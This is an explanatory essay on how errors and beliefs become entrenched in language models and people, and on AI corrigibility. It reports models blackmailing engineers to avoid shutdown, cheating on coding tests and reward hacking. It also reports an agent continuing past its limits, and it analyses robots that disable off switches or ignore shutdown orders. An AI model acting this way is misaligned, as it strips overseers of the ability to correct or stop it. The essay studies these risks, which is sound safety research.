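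The researchers defined giving way broadly. A model failed if it accepted the false claim, or merely suspended judgment, in at least one of five runs. Some models may also have only pretended to agree. GPT-4o invited the user to "walk together on this shared ground" before describing life on a flat Earth, which reads more like make-believe than conviction. The researchers discouraged hypothetical agreement and didn't count openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that models may sometimes have pretended without saying so.

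Models can also cling to some beliefs and give up others too easily in the same task. *AGM-Bench* gave seven models logic problems in which the facts changed several times. The models kept using information that later updates had withdrawn, which resembles belief perseverance in people, and also dropped conclusions that the updates didn't affect. Models trained to reason did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision, but their performance fell faster as the revisions accumulated.

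### What tips the balance

How readily models change their answers seems to depend heavily on where the challenge comes from. They did so most readily when a user wanted them to, even if the user offered no evidence. They did so less readily in DERELAB, where an update stated a fact and nobody urged them to accept its consequences.

This comparison mixes different models and tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of where the challenge comes from. A better experiment would give the same model the same fact twice, once as a user's objection and once as a search result. If models do defer mainly to people, that deference won't do much to correct their errors when they work alone for long stretches, because most of what they read then is data and their own earlier text.

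A model's earlier text also influences whether it keeps a belief. Researchers can delete a model's previous answer from its context, but they can't make a person forget one. *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (Kumaran et al., 2026) found that models favored an answer they had already given, but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. A model could therefore be too sure of its answer before anyone objects and too doubtful afterwards. The momentum in Mythos 5's long cybersecurity run suggests that a model's bias toward its own answer can grow as it adds more text built on the same assumption.

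In Huang and colleagues' experiment, models that reported less confidence at the start were more likely to give way, and their confidence usually fell over several messages before the answer changed. Asking models to rate their confidence with each answer weakened their resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, although research on people had suggested that expressing an attitude repeatedly makes it harder to change. The request may have weakened resistance by bringing out doubts that a plain yes or no would have hidden.

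### One answer, different futures

A model's answer doesn't reveal how much evidence it would take to change it. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. Both should say that the chance of heads is 50%. For someone who began with no idea how biased the coin might be, the right estimate after k heads in n tosses is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Now both watch 16 more tosses, 12 of which are heads. The first person has seen 13 heads in 18 tosses and should raise the estimate to 70%. The second has seen 32 in 56 and should raise it only to about 57%. The second estimate moves less because that person had more evidence to begin with, so the difference doesn't make either person stubborn or gullible.

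Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to test whether a model holds its beliefs as firmly as its evidence warrants. They either showed a model 64 tosses one by one or told it only the total number of heads and tails. Both versions contain the same information about the coin's bias. They picked cases where the model gave nearly the same estimate either way, then added the same 16 new tosses after each version.

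Five of six models changed their estimates by different amounts depending on whether they saw the summary or the full list. Four changed theirs 1.6 to 2.2 times as much after the summary, while Qwen3.8 27B changed its estimate 2.5 times as much after the full list. Qwen3 32B changed its estimate equally in both cases, but not when the researchers asked about the next hundred tosses instead of the next one.

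Li and colleagues also calculated how many new tosses would carry the same weight as each model's old evidence. If the old evidence was 64 tosses, the result should be 64. Across nine models, it ranged from 20 to 53 when the old tosses were listed in full and from 9 to 151 when they were summarized, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When one model was told the coin's bias outright, it ignored all new evidence in answering one question but gave the statement the weight of 54 tosses in answering an equivalent one.

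They propose that a model estimates how much evidence supports its answer afresh from whatever text it rereads, rather than keeping track as it goes. Consistent with this, when three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, they gave 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67, whether the tosses were summarized or listed in full. Among the leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list.

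Coin tosses are much simpler than most questions people ask a model, but the result matters for agents that work for hours, because software regularly replaces their long records with summaries. A summary can preserve an agent's belief while making it easier or harder to overturn. Since the error goes in both directions, no single adjustment will fix it.

### Do people change their minds in the same way?

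*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people who had changed their minds. On ChangeMyView, posters mark any reply that changed their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models then took the poster's role and judged each reply separately.

The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of them were too resistant, four were too easily persuaded, and one was about equally prone to both mistakes. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had persuaded the post's real author, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that hadn't. People responded better to replies that brought in new material, while the models responded better to replies that stayed close to the original post.

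The models' judgments were much closer to one another than to those of the people who wrote the opinions, which suggests that the models share some way of judging arguments that differs from people's. But the models had no stake in the opinions and had to predict which arguments would change a stranger's mind, which another person might also find difficult. The models' resistance depended partly on their assigned role, since all eight became more resistant when Chen and colleagues asked them to judge as an outside observer instead.

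In debates, models and people look more alike. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, close to the 64% that models gave before debating an identical copy of themselves, though the students' estimates varied much more.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, is the best evidence against comparing models to people with self-sealing beliefs. Such people lose trust in their critics, but a sycophantic model accepts criticism too readily. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behavior in 58% of cases. Training may be partly responsible, because the people who rated models' answers tended to prefer agreeable ones.

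A model that readily agrees with users may still not be open to evidence, though. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company soon withdrew it. He et al. tested it before the withdrawal and found that when it reasoned alone about ChangeMyView opinions, it still tended to become more convinced of its first opinion. Its Martingale Score was 0.070, compared with 0.067 for the version tested a week later with slightly different prompts.

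## Can an error become fixed through further training?

Further training can make a model's mistake permanent if the model helps choose what it or its successor learns. A model that labels, filters or grades training data may accept answers that contain its own error. Whether the error then spreads depends on how often the model accepts it compared with the correct answer, and on how much of the checking comes from outside the model.

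### When the grader shares the mistake

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a certain error (the numbers here are invented). A grader with the same error accepts 90% of the answers that contain it and only 30% of the correct ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 24 of the 80 correct ones, so 43% of the accepted answers contain the error. If the developers train the model until it makes the error that often, then repeat the process twice with the same grader, the error's share of accepted answers rises to 69% and then 87%.

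If a share s of the answers contain the error, and the grader accepts wrong answers at rate w and right ones at rate r, the share after the next round is:

sw / (sw + (1 − s)r)

The share of answers with the error falls only if w is lower than r. An outside check can make w lower than r. In the example shown in the table, someone who knows the right answers overrules the grader on a random portion of the answers. The table gives the resulting share with the error.

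| Portion checked from outside | Wrong / right answers accepted | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 30% | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| A quarter | 68% / 48% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| Half | 45% / 65% | 20% | 15% | 11% | 8% |

Checking a quarter of the answers slows the spread but doesn't stop it. The turning point is 37.5%, where wrong and right answers are equally likely to be accepted.

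Research on automatic graders has produced the same rule in another form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders in reinforcement learning. One analysis it describes defines J as 1 minus the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, minus the share of right answers it rejects. The model should learn if J is positive, drift if J is zero, and get steadily worse if J is negative. The grader in the illustration has a J of 1 − 0.9 − 0.7, or −0.6. Results from code-writing experiments fit the rule, although accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones.

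Real graders are usually better than this. One language model that graded math answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, for an overall J of about 0.5. But a grader that is right about most of mathematics may still share a misconception with the model it grades, and J can then be negative on questions that involve that misconception.

The rule also assumes that the model can't learn to trigger the grader's mistakes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Using the correct checker on every second step prevented the collapse, but the model kept producing the word. An outside check can therefore prevent most of the harm without removing the habit.

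A check that works at first may also stop working. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a grader without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes looked more convincing.

### Models that grade their own answers

A version of this loop can occur in image recognition when a network labels pictures itself and then trains on those labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that a network trained this way fits itself to its wrong labels, which researchers call confirmation bias. Part of their remedy was to include a minimum number of pictures with true labels in every training batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the bias gets worse as true labels become scarcer.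 The name is a little misleading, since a person with confirmation bias favors evidence that agrees with a belief, while this network produces the evidence itself.

A language model can grade itself by majority vote. It answers the same question perhaps 16 times, and training rewards the most common answer. If that answer is wrong, training makes it still more common, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the result to an echo chamber. It isn't quite one in Nguyen's terms, because the right answer is only outvoted, and nothing here corresponds to distrust of outsiders.

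*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on any single question, this kind of reward drives a model toward whatever answer it was already most likely to give, whether or not it is right. Experiments have found the corresponding failure in some models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a small Llama model got worse at math under majority voting while its training reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi describe another run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps while the reward rose throughout. Developers who watched only the reward in either run would have thought training was going well.

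Yet rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer often improves it. This raised one model's score on a difficult math competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were, because wrong answers tend to be scattered. If 16 attempts are all wrong and the most common answer appears only three times, those three attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other 13 correctly get nothing.

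### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a second reason why self-grading can work. Training adds up the changes from hundreds of questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. A question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Correct rewards push the weights in a common direction, while mistaken rewards on unrelated questions push them in unrelated directions and largely cancel out.

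To test this, Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the direction of training under various rewards matched the direction under true labels. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means training pushes the model away from the truth. Majority voting scored about 1 on all five models they tried. They then corrupted the true labels, either at random or by a rule applied to every question, such as marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct.

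| Share of labels corrupted | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Scores slightly above 1 are measurement error.) At the same error rate, the shared rule did far more damage. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* analyzes each question separately, so its proof can be correct and still fail to predict what happens in practice. In one of Wilson and colleagues' runs, the model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems it did not train on. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of the 66.

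True labels still worked better than voting. On a larger set of problems, voting raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true labels raised it to 84.5%. The runs were also short, and mistakes were already accumulating slightly faster than they would by chance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of longer training on larger sets of questions, in which every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

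The kind of error therefore matters more than the number of errors. A wrong date for one battle will probably have little effect on training among thousands of unrelated questions. A habit of treating servers as practice copies could affect every computer task in the same way, so a grader that accepted it would keep pushing the weights in one direction. The experiments did not test such a habit, but it has the structure that Wilson and colleagues found harmful.

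Outside checks can require fairly few true labels if developers target them well. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, getting true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another, a program that checked mathematical proofs filtered the majority answers, and models trained on the remaining answers did almost exactly as well as models trained on true labels.

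### Passing an error to another model

Developers often train one model on another's recorded work, which is called distillation. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of such records contained cheating on coding tests. Of six models trained on the records, two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen the records also learned to cheat, so the records may not have made cheating much more common. The real performance of those two stopped improving but did not collapse. Removing records of attempts that had not truly succeeded at the task eliminated the inherited cheating.

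That remedy works only if someone knows which records show real success. If the developers had filtered the records by the test score that the first model had cheated to get, the records of cheating would have ranked among its best.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An error can also persist despite good data because the network has become worse at learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In one version, the program collected 100 data points, and they updated its network 100,000 times on those alone. The program never recovered, even after training on almost a million new data points.

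In a second experiment, an agent that updated its network nine times for every step of experience performed poorly. The researchers then gave its stored experience to an untrained network, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. This showed that the failed agent had collected the evidence it needed but could no longer learn from it. The beekeepers who avoided every striped bee, by contrast, never collected the evidence.

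As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network to random values while keeping the stored experience. This raised one algorithm's typical score on a group of simulated movement tasks from 501 to 656. Erasing the stored experience as well badly hurt performance.

Researchers call the ability to keep learning plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard networks gradually lose plasticity during continual training, until they learn no better than a much simpler network with few layers. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), trained networks on thousands of image tasks and suggested that the primacy bias may result from lost plasticity. It also proposed a gentler form of resetting, which continually returns selected parts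 of the network to random values during training.

Lost plasticity would make any error harder to correct by retraining, but it would make correct beliefs just as hard to change. These networks had trouble learning anything new, whereas an entrenched error, in the sense used here, weakens its own correction. The experiments also used networks much smaller than today's language models, which seem to adopt new beliefs with little difficulty.

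### How deeply can training implant a false fact?

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to make language models believe false claims, for example that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

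The trained model used the claim even when nobody had mentioned it, for instance when it wrote software for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. It also defended most of the 24 false claims under pressure. The researchers told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The trained model often argued back with details from the invented documents. Giving a different model up to 1,200 words and word fragments of reasoning also made little difference. In one case, it recalled that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

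Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal activity. The probes worked with most of the claims and failed only with the most plausible ones.

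A convincing prompt produced a much weaker belief than training did. The prompted model used the false claim in many tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen prompted beliefs by training a model to treat any facts listed in its prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the facts more easily in a long argument than models with the facts trained into their weights. So an error trained into a model's weights can survive arguments that would make the model abandon the same error if it came from a prompt.

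The same results are also evidence that such errors are not permanent. The model knew the right temperature for baking a cake until one round of training replaced that knowledge, so training on true documents should be able to replace the false claim. This fits Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5, where further training made one copy's reasoning less biased. Training may easily remove an error that argument cannot correct, provided the developers know about the error and have training data without it.

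### When users are part of the loop

Users can entrench an error, just as a grader can. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she thinks a certain bridge is 300 meters long. The developers train the next version partly on what users say, and it repeats the figure to her. She takes this for a second opinion and becomes more confident. The version after that learns from her greater confidence, so her one guess has been counted several times.

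Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that such loops could fix a false belief in a whole population. In their mathematical model, an AI and its users estimate an unknown number. Every user keeps making honest observations, and the AI pools the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. The group locks in to a false estimate if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user's stated belief, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means counting the other's stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. With 100 users, values slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Beyond it, the repeated counting makes confidence grow exponentially. The users' own evidence grows only at a steady rate, so it soon has almost no influence.

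In the theorem, "false" means only that the estimate will not settle on exactly the right number, so it could be off by very little. The model also assumes that nobody corrects for the repeated counting, and it leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played users and another copy played an authority that summarized the users' views for them. Opinions on all four topics moved toward an extreme. This shows that the loop can operate when views are exchanged in language, but models playing users may defer to an authority more than people would.

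Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They studied a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages declined among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, variety took a downward turn each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant. They aren't certain what caused the drops. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more error, since people agree more when they learn the truth about something.

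### Trapped priors and rigid minds

Two proposals connect these loops to human psychology. Alexander (2021), in *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality*, tries to explain why some fears and political beliefs seem to survive any amount of contrary experience. He starts from the idea that perception combines raw experience with expectations. If someone with a severe fear of dogs sits in a room with a calm one, her fear makes the experience terrifying, and she remembers it as another bad encounter, which strengthens her fear.

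Someone who reasons correctly would not fall into this trap. Suppose she is 90% sure that the dog is dangerous, and a safe dog is four times as likely to stay calm as a dangerous one. After she sees it stay calm, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to 69%. She becomes trapped only if she then remembers the animal as a dangerous dog, because 69% is still more than half, and later counts that memory as new evidence about dogs. She would then be treating her own expectation as an observation, as Arazo and colleagues' network did when it trained on its own labels.

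Experiments have demonstrated this mechanism in networks, but it remains a hypothesis in people. Alexander supports it partly with the 1979 death penalty experiment and *When Prophecy Fails*, both of which are weaker evidence than they once seemed. Researchers could test it directly by asking some patients who fear dogs to watch a video of each meeting with a calm dog afterward and write down what the dog did. If Alexander is right, their fear should fade faster than that of patients who rely on memory.

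The other proposal begins with canalization, a term from developmental biology for an organism's tendency to develop along the same course despite disturbances. Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues suggest that many mental illnesses involve patterns of thought or behavior that have become similarly fixed. *Chronic pain as an emergent property of a complex system* summarizes the theory as holding that the depth of these patterns largely determines how severe an illness is and how well it resists treatment. In *Deep CANALs*, Arthur Juliani and colleagues extend the theory with ideas from deep learning and compare rigid thinking with the loss of plasticity in artificial networks.

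Experiments show that networks can lose plasticity, but the comparison with people is an analogy. Whether a network loses plasticity depends on its design. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep networks whose units perform only linear calculations don't lose it, and it's unclear from the analogy what the equivalent would be in a brain. A network without plasticity also learns every new task badly. If a general loss of plasticity caused rigid beliefs, people who hold them should be slow to learn unrelated things too, but a person with an immovable belief about vaccines may have no trouble learning a new language.

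## When would an AI discount the people trying to correct it?

An AI system would have a reason to ignore a correction if it were sure enough of its own plan and doubtful enough of the person objecting. It could also ignore one because a mistake kept it from understanding what the person wanted. Either flaw is harder to repair than most because it can make the system ignore the corrections people would usually use to repair it.

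### Would a nearly corrigible system fix itself?

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system which is only roughly corrigible would help people remove its remaining flaws. A system with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants can still predict that she would want that idea corrected, so it reports its doubts and lets her retrain it. If it helps design a successor, it tries to give the successor her preferences, not its own flawed version of them. Each version should then come a little closer to what she wants, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on its sides. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". A system with fixed goals of its own would instead pass those goals on to its successor, along with any mistakes in them.

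The argument assumes that the flaw doesn't affect how the system judges corrections. A system that wrongly thinks its overseer likes long reports will write shorter ones when she complains. But if it wrongly thinks that she complains only when she is confused, it will treat each complaint as a sign of confusion, and it may ignore her while sincerely trying to serve her. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, formalizes this objection for systems that represent human preferences incorrectly. Christiano himself grants that some small changes would push a system out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned from data can't adequately protect a system against failures of that learning.

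He replies that developers can aim for designs whose likely errors are correctable. An AI needs little understanding of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, and a smarter system should predict this better. He also expects people to get plenty of evidence about this long before AI systems become very powerful.

The incidents of 2026 give this reply mixed support. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognized most of the evidence that the original had explained away, so a model can judge evidence badly even when it is able to judge it well. But Anthropic's researchers found the problem while they could still retrain the model.

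In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) doubts that people will catch the flaws that matter most. He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Testing on the lake soon reveals the leaks but little else. Similarly, an AI that has run ten large research projects and helped redesign itself would be working in conditions that no early test reproduced. Developers might also train away the bad behavior they notice without removing its cause, and so lose their evidence of the problem.

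In an invented example, a system has 100 flaws, two of which make it dismiss corrections. Each round of repair removes half of the remaining ordinary flaws but neither of those two. After five rounds, about three ordinary flaws are left. The system is far better than it was, but this kind of repair can't fix two of its five remaining flaws.

Gillen concludes that this route to corrigible AI is nearly certain to fail, though he agrees that every problem people catch improves the odds and admits that someone who sets out to imagine hidden flaws may overestimate the danger. His conclusion rests on thought experiments about systems that don't exist yet, so it supports looking for such flaws more than it supports any estimate of how common they are.

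### The off-switch game

Christiano's system turns off because its overseer wants it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a system that cares only about good results would also have a reason to let people stop it. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

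Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.8, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. If she decides wrongly at rate e, waiting is worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.6 × e = 0.8 − 1.4e

This is more than 0.2 as long as e is below about 43%, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch even if the human often makes mistakes.

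Now suppose the robot wrongly puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.98. Acting at once then appears to be worth 0.92, and waiting 0.98 − 1.04e, so the robot stops deferring once it thinks the human errs more than about 6% of the time. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting would actually be worth 0.66 per action, but the robot acts at once and gets 0.2.

A robot with no doubt would defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and that one with too little confidence will be ineffective, so designers can't solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game's solution to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in a version of the game where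 the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

The illustration simplifies by giving the human the same error rate for both actions. In the original model, she errs mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of that model, she would wrongly stop the +1 action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the −3 action only 5% of the time. The accurate robot would still wait for her decision, and the overconfident one would not.

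It is also reasonable for an AI to distrust some of the people who try to correct it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

### How overconfidence can turn into distrust

The original game has only one round, so the robot never learns how reliable the human is. If the game continues, the robot's overconfidence can make it distrust a human who is nearly always right.

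Suppose the overconfident robot starts with the correct belief that the human overseeing it errs 5% of the time. It defers to her because this is below its 6% limit. Since 20% of its proposals are bad, she stops 23% of them, 19% correctly and 4% by mistake. The robot expected her to stop about 7%. If it won't reconsider its belief that 98% of its proposals are good, it has to conclude that she errs about 22% of the time. It then stops deferring to her, mainly because of the bad proposals she correctly stopped.

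A robot that doubted its own figure of 98% could also consider that its proposals were worse than it had thought. A trusted check on a few of them would show which explanation was right. Once it has disabled the switch, though, it receives no more objections. Like someone who gave up on a good lecture series after one dull talk, it no longer gets the evidence that could correct its judgment.

In the off-switch game, the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, discusses the related problem of an AI that is confident it already knows what people want. Such an AI may treat a correction as uninformative, however much it respects the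 person making it.

### Why a well-meaning robot disobeys

A self-driving car should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches it to manual by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce a trade-off. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to work out what the human wants, then does that. If the human ever makes mistakes, the second robot can do better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying.

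This result assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations where the model omitted some of the things the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. When the model included irrelevant considerations as well as the real ones, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient one. The researchers conclude that designers should prefer a model that includes too much to one that includes too little.

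Suppose a delivery robot thinks its owner cares only about speed and cost. She orders it to take a route that is both slower and more expensive than another. However the robot weighs speed against cost, the other route is better, so it treats her order as a mistake. She actually wanted to avoid a school. Repeating the order wouldn't help, because the robot has no way to represent her reason.

Milli and her colleagues also found a design that isn't affected when a robot overestimates how many random errors a person makes. The theoretically best robot combines the person's orders with its earlier beliefs about what she wants, so it gives the orders less weight if it thinks she makes many such errors. A simpler robot just picks the preferences that would make her orders most likely. If it thinks she is more erratic than she is, it infers stronger preferences in the same direction and takes the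 same actions. This protection covers only random errors, so it wouldn't help if the robot suspected her of lying.

The researchers then gave the simpler robot a way to notice that its model is incomplete. It obeys its first ten orders and estimates her preferences from each order alone. If the action it would choose based on that estimate often differs from the one she ordered, its model is probably missing something she cares about, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this made robots with incomplete models do better and did not harm those with complete ones.

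### Errors that correction doesn't reach

Carey describes a mistake that would pass this test. A robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, and whenever it decides to do "the action", it does the bad one. During the trial period, the human keeps choosing the good one. The robot sees her do what it predicted and concludes that its model is perfect. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could ignore every later order to shut down. The error is entrenched because it makes the robot pass the check that should have exposed it.

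Carey's main example is a programmer's sign error, such as typing a plus instead of a minus. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The robot doesn't know which, but can learn from her orders. There is a 10% chance the robot has the sign error, which makes it think the −50 is +54. The table gives the value of what each robot does, assuming it understands her order.

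| | Risky action is worth 2 | Risky action is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Working robot (90%) | 2 | 1 |
| Robot with the sign error (10%) | 2 | −50 |

If the columns are equally likely, the average is about −1, even though the robot works properly nine times out of ten. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot may decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects to gain 2 or 54 by continuing and nothing by shutting down. It can disregard the human's order without thinking she is unreliable, because on its understanding no order she could give would make shutting down worthwhile. The favorable result in the off-switch game requires the truth to be among the possibilities the robot considers, and here it isn't.

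Carey then supposes that the programmers force the robot to shut down when ordered. The human can now ask for the safe action and press the switch if the robot starts on the risky one, which raises the average to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the point where she could press the switch, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down for no reason. If the reward only makes up for what the robot expects to lose, its choice depends on whether avoiding the switch has some trivial advantage or disadvantage.

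Carey therefore favors a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module. This aim is more modest than getting everything right, but it suits a program with a separate part for each task better than it suits a language model, which uses the same weights for almost everything.

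Researchers have since proposed other ways to make systems accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected any updates, so accepting an update doesn't lower the system's score. The method worked in simple simulated worlds, and with language models when the researchers put the new goal in the prompt. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps five objectives separate, including deference, truthfulness and the reward for the task, and ranks them strictly. He claims this is the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game. Both proposals address a system's reasons for resisting correction, so they might not work on a robot that fails to recognize a correction, like Carey's.

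### Do language models distrust the people who correct them?

Gemini 3 accused Andrej Karpathy of fabricating evidence when he told it the correct year. This is a clear case of a model distrusting someone who corrects it, but we can't tell from one anecdote whether the mistake about the date caused the suspicion, or whether the model would have been just as suspicious of him on another subject.

Models seem to give some sources more weight than others. In Anthropic's replays, a note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 more reliably than a banner on the target's system did. The note was also firmer, so the difference may not be due only to who sent it. Mythos 5 carried on after a reminder of its limits, but it may have done so without doubting whoever wrote it.

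A model can also resist correction because it has something to lose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional situations to avoid being shut down. A model that does this may still think the engineer's judgment is sound.

Slocum and colleagues came closer to a controlled test, because they chose which false facts to implant in their model. The model often defended those facts when challenged, but people often argue with critics they trust, so this isn't evidence that the model distrusted its critics either.

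None of these results shows that a particular error made a model distrust the people correcting it. To test this directly, researchers could train an error into one of two copies of a model. The same person would then correct both copies, with equally good evidence, first on the subject of the error and then on an unrelated subject. If only the copy with the error came to rate the person as unreliable and reject the unrelated corrections, the error would have caused the distrust.

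### Resisting manipulation while accepting correction

In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, Scott Alexander points out that researchers had spent almost a decade asking for AIs that don't fight attempts to change their values. He is responding to the complaint that researchers fault an AI for fighting such attempts and would also fault it for giving in. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but a model that accepts every correction is still easy to abuse, since anyone can claim to be correcting it, so the model has to tell its developers from an impostor.

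The developers can be wrong too. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) applies Christiano's argument to the overseer, who may have no interest in arguments against her moral beliefs or may prefer advisers who agree with her. A perfectly corrigible system would help such a person keep her mistaken beliefs. One commenter on the post replies that a process that keeps looking for errors in its own reasoning could remove them faster than it adds them, provided it starts out well enough.

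Part of the tension disappears if the model uses different standards for different requests. Suppose someone claiming to be the operator tells a model to stop, and continuing is worth −3 if the order is genuine and +1 if it is fake. The model should stop whenever the chance that the order is genuine is above one in four. Now suppose the same person asks it to ignore a safety limit, and doing so is worth +1 if the request is genuine and −3 if it is fake. The model should agree only if the chance that the request is genuine is above three in four. It can therefore obey someone's order to stop even if it doesn't trust them enough to ignore a safety limit at their request. This doesn't help when stopping is dangerous, for instance if the model is running a hospital's power supply.

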